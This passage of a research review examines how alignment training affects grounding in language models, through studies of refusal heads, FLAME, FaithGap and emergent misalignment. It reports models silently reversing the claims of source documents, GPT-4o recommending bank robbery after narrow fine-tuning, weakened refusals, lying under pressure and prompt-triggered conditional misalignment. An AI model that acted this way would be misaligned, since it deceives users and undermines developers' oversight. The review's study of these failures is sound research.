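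At full strength, accuracy rose by 12 points and harmful compliance on AdvBench rose by 74. The trade-off is much less clear at mild settings. At strength 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.2%, or roughly seven more unsafe responses out of about 500. On StrongREJECT, unsafe responses rose from about one in 300 to eight or nine in 300, which is harder to attribute to chance.

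The large effect may reflect general damage to the model more than truthfulness. Strongly altering a model's internal activity can disrupt many behaviours at once, and refusals may be among the first to fail. Some sample responses support this explanation. One begins "I'm't excited to talk about", and another "I'm'd be happy". In an example that the paper presents as truthful, the model gives crime rates for three groups as 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000. The repeated digits suggest that it invented the figures. The model had become more willing to answer, but not necessarily more accurate.

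On the other hand, general damage should also lower accuracy, yet TruthfulQA scores kept rising. This is limited evidence that the push was connected to truthful answers, because the pattern itself came from TruthfulQA and the researchers didn't report accuracy on other factual questions at these settings.

Pushing the model just as hard in random directions and checking whether its refusals fail would help to decide between the explanations. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report this control for this experiment. Their results show that some strong changes that improve TruthfulQA scores also break refusals, but not that becoming more truthful makes a model less safe. The experiment also involved no training on sources.

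### Shared components and a possible remedy

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that hallucination and refusal depend on some of the same attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. To find the heads involved in hallucination, they switched off one head at a time and measured how this changed the probability of a right and a wrong answer:

influence = [log P(wrong) − log P′(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P′(right)]

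P is the probability with the head on, and P′ is the probability with it off. If switching off a head lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and raises that of the right answer by 0.2, the influence is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. The positive value means the head supports the wrong answer.

A similar comparison between refusals and harmful responses identified the heads that support refusals. Some heads appeared in both groups, and the push towards truthful answers reduced the activity of the refusal heads. If one head supports both false answers and refusals, suppressing it to prevent false answers would also weaken refusals.

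This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers call the overlap notable without comparing it with the overlap expected by chance. They also found that interfering with 20 of the shared heads greatly increased harmful compliance. This shows that these heads matter for refusing, but not that their role in hallucination caused the trade-off. The researchers also don't report what happens when they interfere with 20 other heads.

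Their remedy is to protect the refusal information while the model learns something else. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the mixed activity of a model into many simpler features, to find features related to refusal but not to hallucination. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each update that would alter those features:

protected update = original update − its projection onto the refusal features

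The projection is the part of the update that lies along the refusal features, so the rest can change other behaviour without changing those features.

The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless common-sense questions. Such training can also weaken refusals. In the table, "small add-on" means training only a small set of added weights. The protected version uses the same kind of add-on, so the fairest comparison is between it and the "small add-on" version.

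| Training | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Whole model | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Small add-on | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Small add-on, refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The paper lists an average accuracy of 56.15% for training the whole model, but the seven scores it gives for that run average 68.7%. The protected version is therefore about six points more accurate than that run, not 19 as the paper reports. It scored about one point lower than the unprotected add-on and kept the model's refusals intact.

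As a control, the researchers protected 100 random features per layer. This left the AdvBench rate at 3.1%, about the same as no protection, so the choice of features mattered. The method also worked when a tenth of the training examples were harmful. In that test, 4.0% of the protected model's responses on AdvBench were unsafe, compared with 55.2% for the unprotected add-on.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the remedy on the problem that motivated it, the push that raised TruthfulQA accuracy. After common-sense training with protection, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The method can preserve refusals while a model learns to answer common-sense questions, but nobody has shown that it can do so while a model becomes substantially more truthful.

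## Does training for helpfulness and safety weaken grounding?

Training a model to be helpful and safe can weaken or strengthen its grounding. Such training has made models invent less when they summarise a text, but it has also made them add false details to long answers and misreport documents that contradict what the models represent as true. The effect depends largely on which answers the raters prefer and whether the training examples include source texts.

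### Reading tests and invented details

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, one of the first assistants, on their contractors' preferences, it got worse at several standard tests. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to be aligned.

Three of the affected tests measure grounding fairly directly. In SQuAD 2.0, the model answers from a short background text and should reply "Not in background" if the answer isn't there. In QuAC, the model answers a series of questions about one text, and DROP requires simple reasoning with the figures in a passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the expected answer. The models have 175 billion parameters, and each prompt included a few worked examples.

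| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RL | RL mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

SFT had mixed effects, but RL lowered all three scores. The last column shows the repair. During RL, the team kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, so that it maximised

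average of (reward − 0.02 × drift from the SFT version) + 27.8 × average log probability of pretraining text

This recovered most of the loss, and the contractors liked the answers no less. Penalising drift more heavily did not work. In a smaller model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size left the reading scores below GPT-3's and also reduced the reward.

Scores recovered less fully when the prompt contained no worked examples. On SQuAD 2.0, the score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and recovered to 59.9. On DROP, it fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Part of the drop may be due to answer style. An assistant that has learned to reply in full sentences gets a lower F1 score than one that gives only the key phrase, even if both answers are correct. Worked examples show the model which style scores well, which could be why they helped.

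On customers' own requests, the same training improved grounding. Contractors checked tasks such as summaries, where the answer should use only information from the input. GPT-3 invented something in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction training made LLaMA-7B less faithful, but their instruction data had no passages. InstructGPT's contractors ranked some answers to prompts that included a source text, so they could mark down inventions. Few such prompts were needed, since summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts for the reward model.

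InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, where an automatic grader found 25% of GPT-3's answers both truthful and informative. SFT raised this only to 27%, and RL raised it to 75%. However, the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size when pretraining text was mixed into its training. Mixing in that text also lowered the largest model's score, from 75% to 69%, or from 59% to 32% when the prompt told the model to say "I have no comment" if it was unsure. This may be because web pages repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so the text added to restore reading comprehension also made the model more likely to repeat them.

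Training a model to please users can also make its answers less factual. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there were many theories and attributed several to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because too few of their training prompts contained false premises. They also told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and think this trained the model to hedge unnecessarily. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

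### Training on facts the model doesn't know

InstructGPT's contractors wrote the best answers they could for the model to learn from. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training on such answers can make a model less accurate.

The researchers first ran a small experiment on biographies. Llama-2-7B wrote much more accurate biographies when they gave it retrieved documents than when it wrote from memory. They trained the model on the more accurate biographies, which covered 500 people, and trained other copies on biographies it had written from memory for comparison. They then asked the trained models to write about 183 other people without documents, and an automatic checker counted the correct and wrong claims in each biography.

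| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| None, but documents in the prompt | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, its most accurate biographies from memory over its least accurate | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
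| DPO, biographies written with documents over those from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The two SFT runs differ by only about two points, which could be chance with 183 biographies. Using DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate biographies cut its accuracy by more than a third, a drop far too large to be chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to training on information the model had not already learned. A biography written with documents contains details that the model could not have produced without them. Training rewards the model for stating such details, but a few hundred examples can't teach it about people they don't cover. When it writes about someone new, it produces similar details without the knowledge needed to get them right. The model that Yang, Chern and colleagues trained only on correct trivia answers may have learned to guess for the same reason.

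A second cause appeared when they trained the larger Llama-2-70B as a general assistant. They used 3,200 instructions with human answers for SFT, then about 20,000 more instructions for DPO, where the model graded its own answers for helpfulness. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval and compare each model with the one given this standard training.

| Llama-2-70B | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Average share correct | Win rate |
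|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness (standard) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO for accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

DPO for helpfulness made the biographies 22% longer. On average, it added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 30% of the net additions were correct. Grading for helpfulness favoured longer and more detailed answers, but the model didn't know enough facts to fill the extra length accurately.

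This harm was absent or smaller on other requests. On 241 other factual requests, the same DPO stage raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third set, it lowered the share from 54.4% to 52.9% but added seven correct claims for each additional error. Biographies of obscure people are an especially bad case because the model has little knowledge of them.

FLAME first has the model sort the training instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. In SFT, the model learns from human answers to the non-factual instructions, but from its own earlier answers to the factual ones, so it never has to imitate facts it doesn't know. For DPO, FLAME adds a second set of pairs for factual requests. In each pair, the preferred answer has the highest share of claims that a search supports,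 and the rejected one has the lowest. FLAME drops a pair if the two answers differ too much in helpfulness.

FLAME's biographies contained more correct claims than the standard model's and 6.5 fewer wrong ones. FLAME recovered about half of the accuracy lost in standard training, although the pretrained model's 53.1% accuracy comes from much shorter biographies. Sorting the requests seems to matter, since the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8% when the team skipped that step in the DPO stage of a related run. It is less certain that FLAME preserves helpfulness, because Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

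### Repetitive answers and uneven losses

Alignment training can also make it harder to notice that a model doesn't know something. One common check is semantic entropy, which FAITH uses and which rises when a model's repeated answers disagree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from an aligned model. All ten answers meant the same thing on 40% of the questions by a measure based on shared wording, and on 79% by a looser measure.

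On those questions the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the check was no better than chance at finding errors. Scoring answers by the model's uncertainty about each word as it wrote worked slightly better. A wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Alignment training made models give matching answers much more often. The pretrained version of Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 1% of questions, and the aligned version did so for 28.5%. In another family of models, the share was zero after pretraining, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The share was only 0.5% for Tulu-3, an openly documented model that also went through DPO, so the problem depends heavily on the training recipe. A model that has learned the right answer should repeat it, but if it repeats a wrong answer just as consistently,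 a developer's check that uses disagreement between answers to decide when the model should search or abstain won't trigger.

An average score can hide other losses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 549 preference pairs about company filings and held back another 98. Most of the pairs favoured a long analytical answer over a shorter one without the figures and dates, and the rest favoured the right software tool over a wrong one. Yuan repeated the training eight times and tested three skills before and after it:

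| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extract a company's stock symbol, the section and the date from a passage | −0.6 points |
| Write a correctly formatted call to a software tool | −3.5 points |
| Sort a request into one of five categories, replying with the label alone | −30 points |

Performance barely fell on the first task, which is the closest to grounding. This may partly be because at least half of its test passages concerned a company and section that also appeared in the preference pairs. The large loss was on the task that called for bare labels, which looked least like the long answers that the training rewarded. Yuan suggests that the format explains the pattern, but the evidence comes from only three tasks.

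The scoring affected the results as much as the training did. Partway through, extraction accuracy was 99% when Yuan allowed for differences in form, such as "1" for "Item 1", but only 62% under a strict comparison with the expected answers. This is a good reason to suspect that some of InstructGPT's lost F1 points also came from differences in form.

### Documents that contradict the model

Zahraei and colleagues tested what happens when a source is wrong, which none of the previous tests did. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each describing the results of a large study, and asked 22 models for one-sentence summaries. Some of the models were different training stages of the same model. The documents in each pair are identical except for the central claim. For example, one document concludes that babies should sleep on their backs, which is standard medical advice, and the other concludes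 that they should sleep on their stomachs. A faithful summary should state whichever conclusion the document contains.

The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithfulness rate on documents that agree with the model's beliefs − faithfulness rate on documents that oppose them

After DPO, Tulu-3 70B summarised 96.7% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 65.5% of the opposing ones, a gap of 31.2 points. Of the 940 pairs, it was faithful only to the agreeing document in 318 and only to the opposing one in 25, a difference of 293 pairs, or 31.2%. Comparing the two rates removes the effect of ordinary summarising mistakes, which should affect both kinds of document alike.

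Every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a Tulu-3 8B model trained with SFT and no safety examples to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was 30.7 points for safety topics (health, science and social prejudice), 16.8 for plain facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested questions such as whether immigration lowers wages. Models apparently override a document only when they have a firm answer to replace it with.

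The gap grew most during preference training:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After further RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are less faithful. The finished models fit this pattern. For instance, Llama-3.1's gap is 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. But size can't be the whole cause, since the larger Tulu-3 model had the smaller gap until the DPO stage of training.

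A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer still counts as faithful. The failures behind a 30-point gap can range from openly refusing to summarise to reversing the document's claim without telling the user. In one such reversal, the prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated. The document called people with mental illness inherently dangerous, but GPT-4o's summary said the research had found no evidence for this.

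The next table shows what models did with opposing documents on safety topics. "Other changes" includes weakening the claim, calling it false inside the summary, and adding a correction without clearly separating it from the summary.

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently reversed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after SFT | 91% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 36% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
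| GPT-4o | 60% | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 47% | 1% | 10% |

Claude has the largest overall gap of any model but almost never reversed a safety claim silently. It mostly refused instead, usually on documents that attack social groups. On health and science misinformation, it was faithful 88% of the time. Tulu-3 has a slightly smaller gap but reversed the document's claim in almost half of the safety cases, which makes it far more dangerous than Claude for someone who relies on summaries. Gemma-3 27B handled disagreement better. It was faithful to 81% of these documents, and in 24% of all cases it gave a faithful summary with an open disclaimer.

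Asking a model to reason before it summarised widened the gap in 17 of the 22 models, but narrowed it in all four Tulu-3 versions trained with DPO. After reasoning, Claude was faithful to only 10% of opposing documents and 42% of agreeing ones, largely because it started to treat the studies as fabricated. The researchers had in fact made up all of them.

The invented studies probably exaggerate how often models reverse real documents. Zahraei and colleagues also collected 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit and had seven models summarise them, with and without reasoning first. Only two of the 4,592 summaries silently reversed a post. Without reasoning, between 37% and 46% of summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because they weakened the claim. Some of that may be ordinary caution about informal writing, since the study had no matched posts with agreeing claims for comparison.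 Its strict rules also count "the post claims" as weakening a claim that the post states as fact, though many readers would call that careful attribution.

### Is safety training the cause?

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment training. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B twice with Tulu-3's published recipe, once on all the data and once without any examples that showed safety behaviour, such as a refusal or a warning. They repeated some of the remaining examples in the second run so that both runs had the same amount of training.

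| After DPO | All data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on safety tests | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Average score on capability tests | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| FaithGap, safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| FaithGap, facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| FaithGap, contested topics | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| FaithGap, all documents | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The overall gap changed little because rises on other topics partly offset a 7.5-point fall on safety topics. Safety topics make up 386 of the 940 pairs, so their fall alone would have lowered the overall gap by 7.5 × 386/940, or 3.1 points. The rises offset about half of that. With this many documents, the fall on safety topics is probably real, but the rise on facts and mathematics and the overall change could both be due to chance.

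Safety examples therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Training without them made the model much less safe, but more than four fifths of the gap remained even on safety topics. DPO itself added nearly as much to the overall gap without the safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1 points).

A preference for true statements may explain more. Raters and automatic graders usually favour accurate answers, and a model that learns this preference could also apply it when summarising false documents. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues gave pairs of answers, one faithful to the document and one not, to Tulu-3's published reward model. It preferred the faithful answer 97% of the time on contested topics and was evenly split on health misinformation. On false statements of plain fact, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth, it preferred the unfaithful answer 77% of the time. It mostly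 preferred the faithful answer on false mathematics, although models override false mathematics as well.

The researchers wrote those answers from templates to keep their style constant. When they used real summaries instead, the reward model showed no significant preference on safety topics. They also can't say whether DPO is worse than other ways of learning from preferences, because they did not train matched models with different algorithms on the same pairs. The problem could come entirely from the data in the pairs.

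### Reducing the gap

Changing the preference pairs narrowed the gap in faithfulness between agreeing and opposing documents. Zahraei and colleagues reran DPO on the released SFT version of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model was faithful to 97.4% of agreeing documents and 86.7% of opposing ones. This 10.7-point gap was about half the 21.6-point gap of the standard DPO version in the same test.

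The comparison with standard DPO makes this result look better than it is, because the new training still widened the gap. The SFT model it started from had a gap of only 6.3 points in that test. DPO on these pairs added 4.4 points, much less than the 15.3 added by standard DPO. Some of that difference may be because 1,119 pairs is a small amount of preference training. The researchers also didn't check whether the new model was still safe or capable, so a developer can't yet tell how much of either, if any, they would lose in exchange for the smaller gap.

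Telling the model to be faithful is easier but unreliable. An instruction to report only what the document stated and add no opinion raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to opposing documents from 79% to 96%, and Claude's from 67% to 76%, but four of the 15 models tested got worse. Gemma-3 12B fell from 87% to 61% on documents about social groups, because the instruction also ruled out the disclaimers that had let it report a claim while openly disagreeing with it.

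A third approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes. In Gemma-3 27B, the researchers found a pattern that differs between agreeing and opposing documents. Pushing the model along a related direction raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but a push about twice as strong as the best one removed the benefit. The pattern seems to separate phrases such as "according to" from words such as "despite" and "unfortunately", so it may control the language of reporting and objecting more than a general tendency to follow sources.

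### When overriding a source serves the user

A model that always repeats what is in its documents would not be well aligned either. If a parent supplies the document about sleeping on the stomach and asks how to put a baby to bed, the model should answer that the baby should sleep on its back, even if the document contains different advice.

Even for the parent, though, a silent correction is a poor way to help. It makes the leaflet's advice seem sound, so the parent may trust the rest of it. It does more harm to a health official who is collecting dangerous leaflets, because the official would file this one as safe and it would stay in circulation. A refusal wouldn't mislead either of them, but the official would have to read the leaflet unaided.

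As with the misprinted dose, flagging the error serves both, so the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. Under the FaithGap, a bare summary of the dangerous advice scores the same as one with a warning, although the parent is much better off with the warning. A developer who trained a model only to close the gap could therefore end up with a model that repeats dangerous claims without comment, much as the instruction to add no opinion removed Gemma's disclaimers.

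Some output formats leave no room for a warning. If a program uses a model to copy doses from patient leaflets into a database, and the only field is a number, the model has to either repeat a misprint or replace it without a warning. The developer can avoid this by adding a second field for doubts and training the model to use it.

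## Does training on false answers harm behaviour elsewhere?

Training a model to give false answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, even when the answers are harmless. This matters for grounding because Context-DPO and CANOE both train models on passages that contradict what the models have already learned. No known study has tested whether such passages cause the same damage, though indirect evidence suggests they cause less.

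### Wrong medical advice

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced it in four open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 sound answers to medical questions and another on 5,400 subtly harmful ones. They then asked both copies eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 30 times each. The table gives the share of replies that a language model graded as coherent but misaligned.

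| Model | Trained on sound advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 35.0% |

Both copies had the same amount of training, so the medical subject and the training itself can't explain the difference.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect. For health, a training set with 25% wrong answers was enough to cause mild misalignment.

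Training on harmful advice can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice cut its honesty score on *MASK*, the test of lying under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

### The persona account

The leading explanation is that training on false answers strengthens a persona, a character whose traits show across many topics. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of speaker in its training text. Bad medical advice is more likely to come from a malicious or mocking character than from a competent assistant, so training a model to give such advice also strengthens that character's behaviour on other topics.

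Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on wrong answers. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. However, strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did increase errors. More than one persona therefore seems to be involved, and the malicious one may not be the source of the factual errors.

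Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with 35% after training on harmful medical advice. Only about a fifth of their candidate features had an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the effective features. The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination, and mocking or cynical writing. The pages came from a public collection because the developers haven't released the models' training data. The search can't show that such pages created the features.

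Training on the human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. After training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's replies were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random pages. One interpretation is that the character already exists after pretraining, and that training on answers attaches it to the assistant's role. If so, training a model on pages should affect its behaviour less than training it to give answers.

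The persona account has critics. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues consider the effect fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that a test question elicited more harmful behaviour the closer the original model's internal activity on it was to its activity on the training data (average rank correlation between distance and harm −0.73). In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente found that harmful training also makes models worse at playing any character consistently. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question remains open because each account rests on different models and data.

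### False answers that could hurt nobody

Wrong medical advice is both false and dangerous, so training on it can't show whether falsehood alone does damage. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) removed the danger by using arithmetic problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports.

They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the team sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, "Madrid" is a level 1 answer, "London" is level 3, and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" is level 5. The team removed the instructions to be wrong from the training data, leaving only ordinary questions and false answers. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level in each subject,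 and further copies on correct answers.

They measured belief in two ways:

- **Multiple choice:** the model chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer from each level. The measure is the probability it gave to each option, averaged over different orders of the options.
- **A truthfulness probe:** this scored how true the model seemed to consider a statement, going by its internal activity.

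In mathematics, misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The less likely the original model was to give the kind of answer it was then trained on, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on the questions used in the first study of emergent misalignment, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each subject had only five levels of error, so one correlation alone would be weak evidence, but the pattern held in all four subjects and in two other models. General knowledge scores mostly held up, so the misalignment wasn't just a general loss of ability.

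Answers that are more wrong are also more absurd, so these results can't separate the effects of disbelief and absurdity. They also don't fit well with the OpenAI study, in which training on subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned than training on obviously wrong advice. That study's grader counted absurd replies as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more of these replies, which may explain some of the difference.

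After training, different tests gave conflicting evidence about what the models believed. The models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still preferred the correct answer in multiple choice. The probe was less able to distinguish the trained errors from the truth as the errors got worse. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

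### One false fact, written two ways

A second experiment comes closer to isolating belief, because it keeps the false claim the same and changes how the answers present it. The team chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already believed, such as that Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016. For each fact, they collected 120 questions, including practical ones such as whether a phone plan's EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris. They then had the model write two sets of false answers:

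- **Instructed:** the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim that Remain won, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- **Immersive:** the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The team again deleted these prompts before training, so the training data contained no instruction to lie. Any difference between the trained models had to come from the answers.

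The immersive answers did less damage on all 12 facts in the first set of test questions and on 11 in the second, with a tie on a fact about mitochondria. If the two versions were equally harmful, one of them would come out ahead on all 12 facts only about once in 2,000 tries. But the difference ranged from large for Pluto to almost nothing for three of the news events.

To see whether belief explained this, the team used the probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

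surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A high value means the model still represents the true fact as true, and a negative value means the false fact has replaced it. Every model trained on instructed answers stated the false fact, but those with higher values were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the first set of questions, excluding Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its value predicted. Most models trained on immersive answers had negative values, so they had apparently come to believe the false fact.

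A coherent story may have this effect because its details support one another. Another study of implanted facts, *Believe It or Not* (2025), found that direct repetition of the claim and consistency across training documents mattered much more than realism or a credible source.

Disbelief is a plausible cause, but two findings suggest it isn't the whole explanation. In the five-level experiment, misalignment grew as the probe became less able to separate true from false, while in this experiment it was greatest where the probe could still separate them. Also, even among models whose beliefs survived training to the same degree, those trained on immersive answers were less misaligned.

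The wording of the answers may explain part of the gap between the two versions. A model that follows an instruction to be wrong is playing a liar, and its answers may carry traces of that role. On all seven facts the team checked, the instructed answers scored higher for sycophancy in the original model's internal activity. Such traces aren't necessary for emergent misalignment, since Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it with RL that rewarded wrong answers.

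Developers would struggle to catch this kind of data. Two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of the false answers as harmful, compared with at least 76% of answers containing bad medical or financial advice. The damage also didn't consistently appear as weaker refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, training on the instructed answers made the model more harmful than its control for the Brexit fact but less harmful for a fact about German cannabis law.

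### Do altered passages cause the same harm?

Faithfulness training resembles the instructed answers in that the model learns to give an answer it knows is wrong. In the Context-DPO example, it learns to name Željko Komšić as head of state when it knows that the answer is Charles III. But the prompt contains a passage that supports Komšić, and naming him accurately reports the passage even if it is the wrong answer about the world. A model can learn to report passages without learning to lie, so the findings of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues may not apply, though nobody has tested this inference.

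Research on other kinds of bad training data suggests that training changes a model's general character less when the prompt accounts for the bad answers. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues added explicit requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and models learned less of that behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), such prompts reduced the misalignment that came from learning to cheat on tasks, but first training the model on documents to make it believe that such cheating was acceptable did not prevent that misalignment. For altered passages, the prompt's content may therefore matter more than the model's beliefs.

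Harmful text in a prompt can also affect a model's other answers without any training, depending on how the text is presented. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers either as an assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult. Roughly 30% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when the harmful answers appeared as earlier replies, compared with fewer than 1% when they appeared as documents. The gap was smaller, at 16 points, when the text expressed false beliefs instead. Several other models showed no gap. Asking Gemini to continue in the documents' style raised the rate of misaligned answers for financial advice from 0% to 68%. Harmful documents are therefore fairly safe when a model uses them as evidence, but not when it is asked to imitate them.

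A prompt used during training can also give incomplete protection. In *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, with a system prompt describing it as a model that gets trivia obviously wrong but is otherwise truthful. When the model learned from answers it had written itself, it behaved normally without that prompt. With the prompt, 11.6% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when another model had written the answers.

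This could be a serious problem for grounding. If training on altered passages misaligned a model only when its prompt resembled the training data, the trigger would be a passage followed by a question. RAG systems normally use prompts of this form, and a test without documents would miss the misalignment.

Training can also erode a model's distinction between reporting a claim and asserting it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, did this on purpose, because safety tests sometimes need a model with false beliefs. When given a false fact in its prompt, the original Qwen3-8B usually rejected it or named the prompt as its source. They trained the model on documents that treated such facts as true, each with its fact in the prompt. On simple questions about new false facts, training on 10,000 facts raised the share of answers that used the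 fact without naming the prompt from 9% to 86%. They also translated the model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely after training.

Context-DPO and CANOE train on questions about passages instead of on such documents, but both also reward answers that don't mention the passage. If this training has a similar effect, the model might avoid a conflict between what it states and what it believes. But it would also be less able to warn a patient about a misprinted dose, because it would no longer represent the dose as wrong. Answers that begin "according to the passage" might avoid both problems.

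The closest thing to a direct test comes from Bi and colleagues, who found almost no change in TruthfulQA scores after Context-DPO. This is mildly reassuring, because the first models with emergent misalignment did much worse on that benchmark. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It kept its TruthfulQA score but gave misaligned replies when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. The experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* did not use DPO or RL, the methods behind Context-DPO and CANOE, so the risk from those methods could be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

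### Why true answers may add little

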